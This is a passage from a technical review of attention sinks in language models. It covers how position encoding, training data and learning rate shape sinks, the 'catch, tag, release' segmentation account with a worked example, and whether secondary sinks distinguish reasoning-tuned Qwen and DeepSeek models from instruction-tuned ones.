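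| Rotary | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| ALiBi (a penalty that grows with distance) | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| Fixed vector for each position | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned vector for each position | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Learned-distance scheme from the T5 model | 35.53% | 5.45 |

Sinks can therefore form without position encoding, but the choice of encoding can nearly double the number of heads that have a sink. The last model trained poorly, so its figure is weak evidence.

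In models with a vector for each position, those vectors can also determine where the sink is. Gu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, one token repeated many times. The first token was a sink in 62.28% of heads. When they swapped the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens, the share fell to 1.44% at the first token and rose to 57.63% at the fifth.

Llama 2 has no such vectors and loses its sink on repeated tokens. Fu and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss keeps its sink, even though it uses rotary encoding. They attribute this to the learned number b that each head adds to its softmax denominator. If every copy has the same score s and the same value v, and we ignore the effect of distance, the output for token t is

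output(t) = v · t · exp(s) / (exp(b) + t · exp(s))

When s equals b, the output is half of v for the first token and 90% of v for the ninth. Without b, the output would be v for every token, so the model can use this learned number to tell the first copy from the rest.

A more speculative proposal is that the base of the rotary encoding affects where sinks form. The encoding rotates pairs of coordinates at different speeds. For a head with d coordinates and a base B, pair k turns by

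θ(k) = B^(−2k/d) radians per token, for k from 0 to d/2 − 1

With rotary position encoding, the slowest pair of coordinates in a 128-coordinate head turns by about 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens with a base of 10,000, and by about 0.6 degrees with a base of 500,000. A larger base therefore lets a query match the first token's key almost equally well from any distance, so it could plausibly affect the sink, especially in long texts. But models without any position encoding also have sinks, so the base can't be what creates them. A direct test would compare models that differ only in the base.

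### Data and optimisation

Sinks also depend on how long a model trains, how much distinct data it sees, and its learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. In Gu and colleagues' standard run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 out of 20,000. With the same number of steps but only 50 or 100 million different tokens, fewer than 1% of heads developed a sink. With the full amount of data, 2.90% of heads developed one at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 32.23% did at 0.0008.

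Sun and colleagues found similar effects at 7 billion parameters. Doubling the training text to 200 billion tokens raised the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 63.3%. They suggest the share indicates how well optimisation is going, but both studies have exceptions. In Sun and colleagues' models, keeping the learning rate constant raised the share to 56.8% but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. In Gu and colleagues' models, stronger weight decay raised the share from 18.18% to 41.08% while the loss got slightly worse.

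The content of the training data may also matter. Rizwan and colleagues built their texts from a repeating pattern and replaced some of the tokens with random ones. With 15% of the tokens replaced, 9.5% of the model's attention went to the first token. With half replaced, 43.8% did. This fits the idea that heads use a sink when there is nothing useful to attend to. But each figure comes from a single run, and later runs with identical settings differed from each other by more than these two figures do.

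Another proposed cause is the share of code in the training data. The head that Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B, active on code and dormant on Wikipedia, makes this plausible, because a model trained on more code might develop more such heads, but it doesn't show that the share of code changes which tokens become sinks. Gu and colleagues tested four released models on 17 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and emails, and found the first-token sink about equally common in all of them. That counts only slightly against a large effect, because they varied the input text rather than the training data. Training otherwise identical models on different shares of code would be a proper test.

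### Consequences for comparing models

Instruction tuning had a much smaller effect than many of these pretraining choices. Gu and colleagues compared four base models with their chat versions. The share of heads with a first-token sink changed by less than one percentage point in the three Llama models and fell from 97.49% to 88.34% in Mistral 7B. In their small models, changing only the learning rate or the opening token in pretraining produced shares from 2.90% to 74.11%.

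When two models were pretrained separately, a difference in their sinks is therefore weak evidence about how they were later tuned. Comparing two models tuned from the same base removes most of these causes, but not necessarily all. Developers often raise the rotary base when they adapt a model to longer texts, so even related models can differ in position encoding.

The opening tokens can differ too. DeepSeek's reasoning-tuned versions of Qwen start with a BOS token, which the original Qwen models don't have. Gu and colleagues' experiments show that a fixed opening token strongly attracts the sink.

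## Whether sinks divide the context into segments

Sinks often fall on boundaries, but the experiments published so far don't show that language models use them to divide their context. An account called "catch, tag, release" explains how they could, and a small worked-out model proves that the mechanism is possible. Researchers have shown that boundary tokens in real models attract attention and sometimes hold a summary of the text before them, but these findings don't show that the tokens label the text after them.

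### What dividing a context would mean

A sink divides a context if the tokens after it receive a shared label, and later layers use that label to treat them as a group. The label is a vector. When token t gives a share a(t,b) of its attention to a sink b, the head adds

a(t,b) · v(b)

to its output for t. If v(b) is long enough, every token that attends to b moves in the same direction.

The label distinguishes a segment only if tokens outside the segment don't receive it. The causal mask prevents tokens before the sink from attending to it, but tokens after the next boundary still can, so they would have to switch to a new sink with a different value vector. Fesser and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. A first-token sink that all tokens attend to about equally therefore can't divide the context into segments.

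A later head could use the label by giving higher scores to tokens that share it. Suppose a token is in a 100-token message that follows 900 other tokens. If all scores are equal, the token gives its own message 10% of its attention. If a shared label adds 5 to the score, that share rises to 94%, because adding 5 multiplies a token's weight by exp(5), or about 148. A sink without a label reduces attention to the message and to the earlier tokens by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays at 1 to 9 however strong the sink is. This ratio is therefore a better sign of division than the strength of the sink.

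A sink may sit at a boundary without having any of these effects. It may form there because a line break has a suitable embedding, and its value vector may be close to zero.

### Catch, tag, release

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal, a mechanism called "catch, tag and release" after the way marine biologists track fish. A sink first attracts the attention of the tokens after it (catch). The head then adds the sink's value vector to all of them (tag). The tokens carry this vector along the residual stream (release), where later layers can use it to identify them.

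Zhang, Khan and Papyan apply this only to sinks beyond the first token. They accept that the first-token sink may act as a bias or switch attention heads off, but argue that neither role explains why a model would need several sinks whose positions depend on the text.

The theorem concerns a simple task. The input is a list of numbers containing a separator, and the model must return the average of the numbers after the separator. The separator's position varies, so the model has to find it each time.

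The model has two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. It represents a number x by the vector (x, −1) and the separator by (0, −s). The first coordinate holds the number, the second holds the tag, and s is the tag strength.

In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. This is xy + 1 for two numbers x and y, and s for a number and the separator. The number x(i), if it comes after the separator, gives the separator this share of its attention:

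a(i,sep) = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(x(i) · x(k) + 1)), summed over all numbers x(k) up to i

The share approaches 1 as s grows. The value matrix removes the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator has the value (0, s) and every number has the value (0, 1). Adding the head's output to the residual stream changes the tag of each number after the separator from −1 to about s − 1. Numbers before the separator can attend only to numbers, so their tags become −1 + 1 = 0. The separator attends almost entirely to itself, so its tag becomes about −s + s = 0.

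In the second layer, the last token T gives token j the score

score(j) = (b · x(T) + d · tag(T)) · tag(j)

where b can be any number and d must be positive. For large s, this score is very high for tagged tokens and close to zero for all others, so the tagged tokens share nearly all the attention. The second value matrix keeps only the first coordinate. As s goes to infinity, the output approaches the average of the numbers after the separator.

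### A worked example

An example is the sequence 0.5, 0.9, separator, 0.2, 0.4, with s = 10, b = 0 and d = 1. For the last number, the separator's exponential is exp(10), or about 22,026, while the exponentials for the four numbers add up to 13.4. The last number therefore gives the separator 99.94% of its attention, and its tag rises from −1 to 8.995.

| Token | Tag after the first layer | Attention from the last token in the second layer |
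|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | about 0% |
| 0.9 | 0 | about 0% |
| Separator | about 0 | about 0% |
| 0.2 | 8.996 | 50.4% |
| 0.4 | 8.995 | 49.6% |

The output is 0.504 · 0.2 + 0.496 · 0.4, or 0.299. The correct answer is 0.3, while the average of all four numbers is 0.5.

The separator here is a broadcast sink, with a value vector ten times as long as a number's. A no-op sink would not work, because if the separator's value in the first layer were zero, the numbers after it would keep tags of about −1 and the separator would keep its tag of −10. In the second layer, the last token would then attend almost entirely to the separator, and the output would be close to zero.

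### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a particular choice of weights solves the task. It doesn't show that every solution needs a sink, although the paper's abstract says that tasks like averaging "necessitate" the mechanism. The revised version for NeurIPS, *Attention Sinks*, is more careful, describing a minimal problem that the mechanism can solve and reporting that the mechanism emerges when a model trains on it. This result is useful support because it shows that training can find the solution without anyone setting the weights by hand.

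A model with feed-forward blocks could also label segments without a sink. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the 1,000th token still gives 0.1% of its attention to an earlier separator and receives a small part of the separator's value. Tokens before the separator receive none of it. A feed-forward block could turn this small difference into a clear label. A model with no sinks at message boundaries may therefore still divide the conversation into messages.

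Longer texts need a higher tag strength. Suppose the separator comes near the start of 10,000 numbers that are all about 0.3. With s = 10, only about 43% of the last number's attention goes to the separator, so the last number receives a weaker tag than the numbers just after the separator. In the second layer, most of its attention goes to the first few hundred numbers after the separator, so the output is no longer an average over the whole segment. Raising s to 20 largely solves this.

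The theorem covers only one separator, which is a more serious problem for conversations. In the sequence 0.5, separator, 0.9, separator, 0.2, 0.4, both separators have the same value vector, so 0.9 receives the same tag as 0.2 and 0.4. The model returns about 0.5, the average of all three, instead of 0.3, the average of the last two. Because the tag doesn't identify which separator a number follows, a model would need sinks with different value vectors to distinguish several messages.

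Sinks with massive activations seem poorly suited to distinguishing segments. In Llama 2 7B, normalisation makes their hidden states almost identical, so their value vectors should be almost identical too. The sinks that Wong and colleagues counted in reasoning traces have the same limitation, because their method finds only sinks that closely resemble the first token. Such sinks could still distinguish segments if small differences between their hidden states survived in some heads, but this would have to be measured.

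### Clusters in Phi-3 Medium

Zhang, Khan and Papyan looked for the mechanism in a real model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. They gave it a prompt and examined one head in its third layer. The head had two sinks, and later tokens attended strongly to one or the other. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce each token's output from this head to two or three numbers, which they displayed as colours. The tokens formed groups according to the sink they attended to.

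These groups follow almost directly from the attention formula. If a token gives 90% of its attention to a sink, 90% of the sink's value vector goes into the token's output, so tokens that attend to the same sink will have similar outputs. The colours don't show how large the difference between groups is, because the researchers rescaled the numbers to fill the colour range. The sink token also had an unusually large coordinate, which appeared in the outputs of the tokens that attended to it. This is better evidence because a no-op sink would not produce it, so at least one of the two sinks probably broadcasts something.

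The researchers found similar groups in the residual stream at layer 17 and took this as evidence that the model had used the tags. But a tag can persist in the residual stream for 14 layers without any head using it. Tokens in the same part of a text are also likely to have similar vectors because they share a subject and a range of positions. If removing the sink's value vector in layer 3 made the groups in layer 17 disappear, the tag would be responsible for them. A further test of the model's answers would be needed to find out whether it uses the groups.

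### The pruning comparison

Zhang, Khan and Papyan also tried to break the mechanism by pruning the model, which means setting many of its weights to zero. They argue that a pruning method that destroys low-rank structure should also destroy the sinks and the tags, because the weight matrices in the theorem have low rank, meaning that they respond to only a few directions of the input.

They compared three methods that each compress Phi-3 Medium by 50%. Wanda and SparseGPT keep a sparse set of weights, while OATS approximates each weight matrix W by a sparse matrix S plus a low-rank product:

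W ≈ S + U · Vᵀ

In one head of layer 2, the sinks remained after compression with OATS but disappeared when the researchers set the low-rank part of that layer's query, key and value matrices to zero. In a head of layer 36, Wanda and SparseGPT removed a sink that both the original model and the OATS version had.

The researchers then tested the three compressed models on MMLU with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. If sinks keep the examples separate, losing the sinks should do more harm as the number of examples grows. The models scored about the same without examples, and the OATS model's lead grew as the researchers added them. The SparseGPT model did not improve with more examples.

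This agrees with the account, but the low-rank part of a weight matrix affects much more than sinks. It may also help a head copy from an earlier example or match a question with a similar one. Prompts with more examples are longer too, and the models pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT may be worse at handling long prompts. A useful control would replace the examples with the same amount of irrelevant text. A more precise experiment would leave all weights unchanged and remove only the later sinks' value vectors.

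Yu and colleagues intervened more directly on later sinks and found that moving attention away from them usually improved accuracy on MMLU. This is evidence against segmentation, because accuracy should usually have fallen if the sinks kept parts of the prompt apart. But they changed one head at a time, so other heads could have supplied the same label.

### Labels or summaries

The NeurIPS version of the paper adds probing experiments, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read a property from a model's internal vectors. *Attention Sinks* reports that the tags carry information such as whether a statement is true. It also reports that the mechanism extends to reasoning-tuned models and to models that normalise their queries and keys, in which sinks are just as common.

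If a tag indicates whether a statement is true, its value vector must depend on the text. A sink with nearly the same hidden state everywhere can't provide this, so these sinks can't all be of the fixed kind found in Llama 2 7B. Because of the causal mask, a full stop can attend only to the text before it, so any truth value it encodes concerns an earlier statement. The tag passes this information to later tokens without necessarily marking them as a separate segment. Even if a probe can recover the information, the model may not use it.

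Other work also suggests that punctuation tokens can hold summaries of the preceding text. *SepLLM* (2024) describes models whose tokens can attend only to nearby tokens, the initial tokens and separators such as commas and full stops. During training, such a model has to condense each segment into the key and value of its separator, because later tokens have no other access to distant text. This shows that separators can hold summaries when the architecture requires it. Such summaries are less necessary in ordinary models, where later tokens can attend to the original words.

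*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation, articles and other common function words consistently lowers performance, even when another language model chooses which deletions are safe. But deleting a full stop also removes information about where a sentence ends, whether or not the full stop was a sink.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing internal vectors instead of the text. They fine-tuned small versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models reached 93% to 96% accuracy. Then, one layer at a time, the researchers either set the vectors of all full stops and question marks to zero, or kept only those vectors and zeroed the rest. Punctuation is necessary at a layer if the first change greatly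 reduces accuracy, and sufficient if the second does not.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one layer of DeepSeek and no layers of Gemma. Even the GPT-2 result is weak evidence about boundaries between sentences, because the question mark accounts for most of it. In the last five layers, keeping the question mark alone was enough for high accuracy. The example prompt ends with the question mark, so the model probably produces its answer from that position, and whatever it has computed must be there by the final layers. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers.

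In a second, more direct test of full stops, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector of a prompt's first full stop with the one from another prompt, then asked about the other prompt's first sentence. For example, they replaced the vector of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple" and asked whether Ben is purple. DeepSeek answered as if it had read the other sentence in about 60% of cases when the swap was at layer 4, compared with about 20% at most other layers. GPT-2 also showed its strongest effect at layer 4, while Gemma showed almost no effect.

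These swaps are the most direct evidence that a full stop can carry the content of a sentence to later tokens. But they tested what the full stop holds about the sentence before it, not whether the model treats the sentence after it as a group. The researchers also chose tokens by their punctuation, without measuring whether each one was a sink. And they had trained the models heavily on one task, so the summaries may be less common in general use.

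### Where the attention goes in Mistral 7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, counted where all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B direct their attention in ordinary prose. He used 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and sorted the attention by the position and type of the token that received it. He set sinks aside first, including the BOS token, the first 64 positions of each passage, all line breaks and any token that took more than 5% of the attention in a passage. Together these tokens received about 60% of all attention. The rest was distributed as follows:

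| Where the remaining attention goes | Share |
|---|---|
| The token itself and the 64 tokens before it | 52.5% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Earlier occurrences of the same token, or tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Numbers and format tokens | 3.2% |
| Starts of sentences and paragraphs | 2.5% |
| Matching quotation marks and brackets | 0.1% |

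The starts of sentences and paragraphs receive about 1% of all attention, and few heads have them as their main target. All but 43 heads mainly target one of four other categories: content words far back, the previous token, the band from 17 to 64 tokens back, and the token itself. Any heads that mainly target sentence or paragraph starts are among those 43.

This makes it unlikely that Mistral 7B often retrieves the position where a sentence begins, but the count is only weak evidence against labels. A label would lead tokens to attend to other tokens anywhere in the same segment, and the census doesn't sort attention by segment. It also excludes line breaks, which are among the most likely places for a sink that divides the context.

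Oskin's measurements of the line breaks themselves are more informative. At layer 2, the first line break's vector was 712 times as long as a typical token's. The second, third and tenth were of ordinary length, as was the typical line break among the 502 he measured. The passages averaged about five line breaks each, so most paragraph boundaries had no massive activations. The model marks only the first line break, just as Llama 2 7B marks only the first full stop, so it can't be using these sinks to separate each paragraph from the next. Weaker sinks without massive activations could still separate them.

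Oskin also took the attention a head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over its last 64 tokens. In the first layer and in layer 8, this did more damage than turning the head off. The result suggests that most of this attention goes to no-op sinks, which carry no label.

### Boundary tokens that change the reading

Some boundary tokens affect how a model uses the text around them. The strongest candidate for a dividing sink is the end-of-sequence token, which developers place between training documents. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* describes an experiment that replaced one token in the middle of a text with this token. In a model without gated attention, the inserted token was the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of tests, displacing the first token. With gated attention, it was the strongest sink in 71% to 99% of tests, although the sink was several times weaker.

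This differs from the result of Fu and colleagues, whose fixed token became the sink only very early in the text. The difference may arise because an end-of-sequence token occurs at many positions in training, while the fixed token was always in the same place. Chat markers also occur at many positions, so they may be able to become strong sinks deep in a conversation.

*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) tested the end-of-sequence token as a separator between a document and 256 or 512 tokens of unrelated text placed before it. For models trained with an ordinary causal mask, replacing that token with a line break raised perplexity and made the unrelated text more distracting. Models trained with document masking did better with the line break. The mask had hidden earlier documents during training, so these models never had to use the end-of-sequence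 token to ignore them.

So a model can learn from its training data to treat a particular token as a boundary. A strong sink on that token could explain part of the lower distraction because it reduces attention to the unrelated text, but it also reduces attention to the current document in the same proportion. To favour the current document, the model would also need a label or some other feature that distinguishes the two texts. The experiment doesn't show whether that feature comes from the sink.

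*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) tested an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on looking up a key in a list of examples. Separating the examples with line breaks instead of spaces raised attention to the correct key by 25% relative to the other keys. A plain sink can't explain this difference, because it would have reduced attention to all the keys by the same proportion. The line breaks must have changed the query or key vectors of the surrounding tokens, perhaps by labelling the examples or just by making them easier to parse.

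*Think in Sentences* (2026) adds a special delimiter between sentences. On school mathematics problems, the last token of each sentence attended much more to this delimiter than to full stops or line breaks. The paper interprets the delimiter as a signpost between units of thought. But a fixed token that recurs throughout training can attract attention simply because it is easy to recognise, as Gu and colleagues' experiments with fixed opening tokens showed.

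None of these experiments removes a sink from the middle of a text and checks whether the model still keeps the parts separate. A test could use two messages that give different values for the same name, followed by a question about the second message. The researcher would find heads in which the second message's marker is a sink with a long value vector, and set only that vector to zero, leaving the text and the attention weights in those heads unchanged. If the sink supplies the label, the model should confuse the two values more often, and the second message's tokens should attend more to the first message. Replacing the vector with the one from the first message's marker should have a similar effect, but making the same changes to an equally strong sink in the middle of a message should not have these effects.

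## Whether sinks tell reasoning-tuned models from instruction-tuned ones

Sink placement doesn't reliably distinguish reasoning-tuned models from instruction-tuned ones. This is true even of secondary sinks, the most promising candidate for a difference, which form in the middle layers and can appear thousands of tokens into a text. When related Qwen models process the same reasoning traces, secondary sinks form in the same layers with or without reasoning training, and neither kind of model consistently has more of them.

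### Sinks deep in a reasoning trace

Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks in reasoning traces that DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Qwen3-32B generated for mathematics problems. In an example from DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary up to layer 22. After that layer, their hidden states had norms several orders of magnitude larger than those of ordinary tokens, while their keys and values had smaller norms. The first-token sink has the same features, but it forms in an early layer and lasts through most of the network. Secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers and received less attention than the first-token sink.

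Secondary sinks have short value vectors, which suggests that they are no-op sinks and therefore poor candidates for dividing a trace into parts, such as successive attempts at a solution. The tokens they fall on are also poorly suited to marking boundaries between parts. In Qwen3-14B, line breaks and spaces each made up about 20% of the secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues sorted by token, and the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9 together made up 32%. Wong and colleagues call such tokens semantically uninformative, but a digit can be essential to a mathematical solution, and it rarely marks where a part of the text ends.

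Wong and colleagues gave 11 model families the same traces, all written by DeepSeek-14B. Thirty traces were for problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and 500 were for a second set of problems. Secondary sinks occurred in Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, in the mathematical versions of both, in Qwen3, and in QwQ, Qwen's earlier reasoning model. They also occurred in three of DeepSeek's five reasoning-tuned models, all three built on Qwen. Llama 3.1, CodeLlama and Mathstral had none. The paper's main text omits Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from its list, but the appendix reports exactly one secondary sink per trace for it.

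### How a middle layer forms them

Wong and colleagues followed 75 tokens in DeepSeek-14B that later became secondary sinks. When these tokens entered the feed-forward block of layer 22, their vectors had low cosine similarity to the first token's vector, but the block's output was almost parallel to that vector. They also applied principal component analysis to the block's inputs for 250 sink tokens and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation. When they fed the main directions through the block one at a time, the block turned each one into the same sink direction.

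This resembles the amplifying block that creates the primary sink, but the trigger must be different. The first token can attend only to itself, whereas token 1,120 can attend to more than a thousand earlier tokens. The layers before the block must therefore separate a few line breaks and digits from the many others in the trace. By layer 19, tokens that would become sinks formed a different cluster from other uninformative tokens. Wong and colleagues also replaced such a token's hidden state, attention output or feed-forward output in one layer with the average for ordinary tokens. This often prevented the sink from forming, especially in later layers. Their experiments don't explain why one digit becomes a sink and an identical digit nearby doesn't.

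The longer the vector that the block writes, the more attention the sink gets and the more layers it lasts. Simple geometry suggests why. Let N be the length of the part of the token's vector that points in the sink direction, and r the length of everything else in it. If the first token's vector points exactly in the sink direction, then

cos(h_t, h_0) = N / √(N² + r²)

The cosine stays above 0.95 as long as r is less than about a third of N. A token therefore stops counting as a sink when r reaches about 330 if N = 1,000, or about 33 if N = 100. Later layers keep adding to r, so a token with a larger N remains a sink through more of them. Normalisation also leaves less of the token's own content when N is large compared with r, which brings its key closer to the usual sink key. The measured lifetime depends partly on the 0.95 cut-off that Wong and colleagues chose, and a lower cut-off would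 lengthen it for every secondary sink.

### The weaker first-token sink

The first token's sink score in DeepSeek-14B falls gradually to its lowest point in the middle layers, then rises. Secondary sinks appear near the low point, and Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for the weaker first-token sink.

The decline begins before secondary sinks exist, so competition from them can't have started it. Secondary sinks also can't compensate for the decline for every token. In the example above, the causal mask prevents the first 1,120 tokens from attending to any secondary sink, so they must rely on the primary sinks even in the middle layers. The decline may instead occur because heads in the middle layers are active more often and need a sink less. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that how much attention goes to sinks in these layers depends on the input.

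Two experiments could test the compensation account. One would use Wong and colleagues' replacement method to prevent the secondary sinks from forming, then check whether the first-token sink gets stronger. The other would check whether the first-token sink has the same low point in Llama 3.1, which has no secondary sinks. If it does, models can evidently manage without compensation.

### Sink levels

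Wong and colleagues assign two secondary sinks to the same level if they form in the same layer and last equally long. QwQ-32B has three levels and Qwen3-14B has six. In QwQ-32B, 37 of the 38 secondary sinks in the AIME traces formed in layer 38. In Qwen3-14B, 74% formed in layer 9, 14% in layer 8 and 9% in layer 38.

In most of the model families tested, larger models had fewer levels. Qwen3-32B doesn't fit this pattern well. It had 33,727 secondary sinks in the 30 AIME traces, or more than 1,100 per trace. Nearly all of them formed in layers 7, 8 and 9, one to three layers after its primary sinks, which form in layer 6.

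The sinks in layer 38 of Qwen3-14B may come from post-training. The appendix figures imply about 720 of them in the AIME traces, compared with at most 213 in the base model. This is the clearest sign in the data that post-training can add sinks in a new layer. However, Qwen trained this model both to reason and to answer directly, so the new sinks can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which also support both modes, have all their secondary sinks in layer 16, as do their base models.

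### Related models reading the same text

The appendix makes it possible to compare several versions of one model on identical text. The table gives the number of secondary sinks in the 30 AIME traces, followed by the number in the 500 other traces:

| Model line | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87 / 258 | 94 / 222 | DeepSeek: 75 / 214 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72 / 497 | 59 / 309 | DeepSeek: 52 / 413; QwQ: 38 / 116 |
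| Qwen3 4B | 86 / 504 | 80 / 623 | 81 / 645 |
| Phi-4 | – | 30 / 500 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | DeepSeek: 0 / 0 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that models with extensive post-training on reasoning data have stronger secondary sinks. If "stronger" means more numerous, the table doesn't support this conclusion. Among the 14-billion-parameter models, the reasoning-tuned one has the fewest secondary sinks in both sets, although the differences are small. If sinks occurred independently, a count of 87 would vary by about 9 in either direction by chance. Reasoning training might still make each sink attract more attention, but the appendix gives only counts.

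The 32-billion-parameter models are harder to fit to any rule. On the 500 traces, QwQ has 116 secondary sinks, the instruction-tuned model has 309 and DeepSeek's model has 413. The instruction-tuned model falls between the two reasoning-tuned ones, so any threshold on the number of sinks would put at least one of the three in the wrong group.

The cleanest comparison is between the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-4B that Qwen released in August 2025. They have the same size and position encoding, and almost the same number of sinks. But the Instruct version is an update of the original Qwen3-4B, which could already reason, so it may also have had reasoning training. The original model had 105 and 692 secondary sinks, more than either successor.

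Phi-4 had exactly one secondary sink in each of 530 traces, and its reasoning-tuned version had none. Because the count never varied, the sink may be a fixed token in the chat template, which a different template could remove. The reasoning version also has a different rotary base, which could be another explanation for the difference.

The layer where secondary sinks form varies much less between versions of a model than the number of sinks does. In the AIME traces, every secondary sink in the Qwen2.5 14B line formed in layer 22, whether the model was base, instruction-tuned or reasoning-tuned. In the 32B line, at least 97% formed in layer 38, and in the 4B line all formed in layer 16. Pretraining apparently determines where these sinks can form, and later tuning mostly changes how many tokens trigger them. DeepSeek-14B had no more secondary sinks than the related models, even though it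 generated the traces.

### Mathematical training

Mathematical training goes along with a much larger change. Qwen made its mathematical models by training its general ones further on mathematical text, before any tuning for conversation. Wong and colleagues found these numbers of secondary sinks in the AIME traces:

| Model | General version | Mathematical version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0 | 356 |
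| Qwen2 7B | 7 | 68,709 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0 | 2,777 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 95,854 |

Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that secondary sinks support stronger reasoning. All four mathematical models are base models, so the increase can't come from tuning on conversations or from reinforcement learning. It might reflect the mathematical content or the worked solutions in the training text. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models also have secondary sinks, so the sinks don't require specialised mathematical training.

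A less interesting explanation is that the texts were too long for the mathematical models, which have a context window of 4,096 tokens. The AIME traces can be more than twice that long. Hidden states often become abnormal beyond the length a model was trained on, and the cosine test might then count thousands of tokens as sinks. The counts partly support this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had about 3,200 secondary sinks per AIME trace and 300 per trace in the second set, a ratio of almost 11 to 1. In Qwen3-14B, which has a longer window, the ratio was about 3.4 to 1. Counting only sinks in the first 4,096 positions would show whether this explanation is right.

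The rotary base also differs, at 1,000,000 in the general models and 10,000 in the mathematical ones. In *What Are You Sinking?*, Ruscio and colleagues (2025) argue that position encoding influences which sink pattern develops. Wong and colleagues take that work to suggest that a larger base weakens the first token's advantage and allows more sinks elsewhere. They find that Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ fit this account but CodeLlama does not, since it has a base of 1,000,000 and no secondary sinks. The mathematical models fit even less well, because they have the smaller base and by far the most secondary sinks.

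The mathematical models also show that the apparent effect of reasoning training depends on which model is used for comparison. In the AIME traces, DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model has 1,284 secondary sinks and ordinary Qwen2.5-7B has 32, so reasoning training seems to increase the number fortyfold. But Vauban's research brief *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reasoning in LLMs* pairs the DeepSeek model with its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 95,854. In that comparison, reasoning training seems to remove almost 99% of the sinks. Even this may be an effect of length, since DeepSeek trained its model to write long traces, which could have made its hidden states normal again at positions beyond 4,096.

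### Attention in reasoning-tuned models

*Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which sentences in a reasoning trace matter most, compares attention more directly. It examines "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few sentences. The study ran the same traces through a reasoning-tuned Qwen-14B model and its base version, and looked at the 16 most concentrated heads in each. In these heads, the sentences that received the most attention got 1.8 times as much in the reasoning-tuned model as in the base model. But the study found no such difference between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and calls the conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

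The study measured attention by sentence, so the favoured sentences may draw attention because their content is important or just because they contain a sink. The second explanation would fit the results, since the Qwen-14B models have secondary sinks and show a difference, while the Llama models have neither. For this explanation to hold, reasoning training would have to make each sink stronger, because the number of sinks barely changes between the Qwen versions. Researchers could test this by checking whether the favoured sentences contain the secondary sinks and whether the difference disappears when they leave those tokens out.

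*Attention Sinks* reports that catch, tag and release spans more heads in reasoning models and explains more of the variation in their hidden states. This would be better evidence than a count of sinks, because it concerns what sinks add to other tokens. The finding is hard to connect with secondary sinks, though, because secondary sinks have short value vectors and tagging requires long ones, so the additional heads may use other sinks. Attributing the difference to reasoning training would also require comparing models with the same base on the same text.

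Models still have the main attention sink after reasoning training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from its much larger R1 model, one built on Llama and two on Qwen. They measured where the final answer's tokens directed their attention, averaged over all layers and heads, using 100 samples from each of two datasets. All three models gave noticeable attention to the BOS token, so a strong first-token sink doesn't show that a model lacks reasoning training.

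The tags that open and close the reasoning received very little attention. Zhang, Lin and colleagues infer that the tags mark the boundary rather than store a summary of the text before it. The closing tag is the clearest boundary in the sequence, so if models divided their context with strong sinks, it would be a natural place for one. However, an average over all heads could hide a sink in a few of them. The tag could also affect the answer without attracting much attention, for example through the tokens right after it.

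They also found heads in the middle layers that follow the reasoning step by step while the model writes its answer. In the Llama-based model, the ten heads that attend most to the reasoning are mainly in layers 8 to 16. The attention of such heads moves forward through the trace and often stops near words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the model begins to check a result or try another approach. This is almost the opposite of a sink, since the target changes every few words of the answer. It suggests that researchers looking for signs of reasoning training should examine both sinks and heads that retrieve content. But without the same measurement in the original Llama and Qwen models, it isn't clear that reasoning training created these heads.

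### Anchors on "Okay" and on a blank line

Qwen3-8B can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention the model's generated tokens give to the opening tokens of the reply. With reasoning on, the word "Okay" at the start of the trace received 3.18 times as much attention as the average of the other prompt tokens. With reasoning off, the blank line after the empty reasoning block received 5.27 times the average.

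They then combined these openings in different ways. The table shows the accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and how often the word "wait" occurred in all the answers:

| Start of the reply | Correct answers | Uses of "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reasoning block and blank line | 83.2% | 2,082 |
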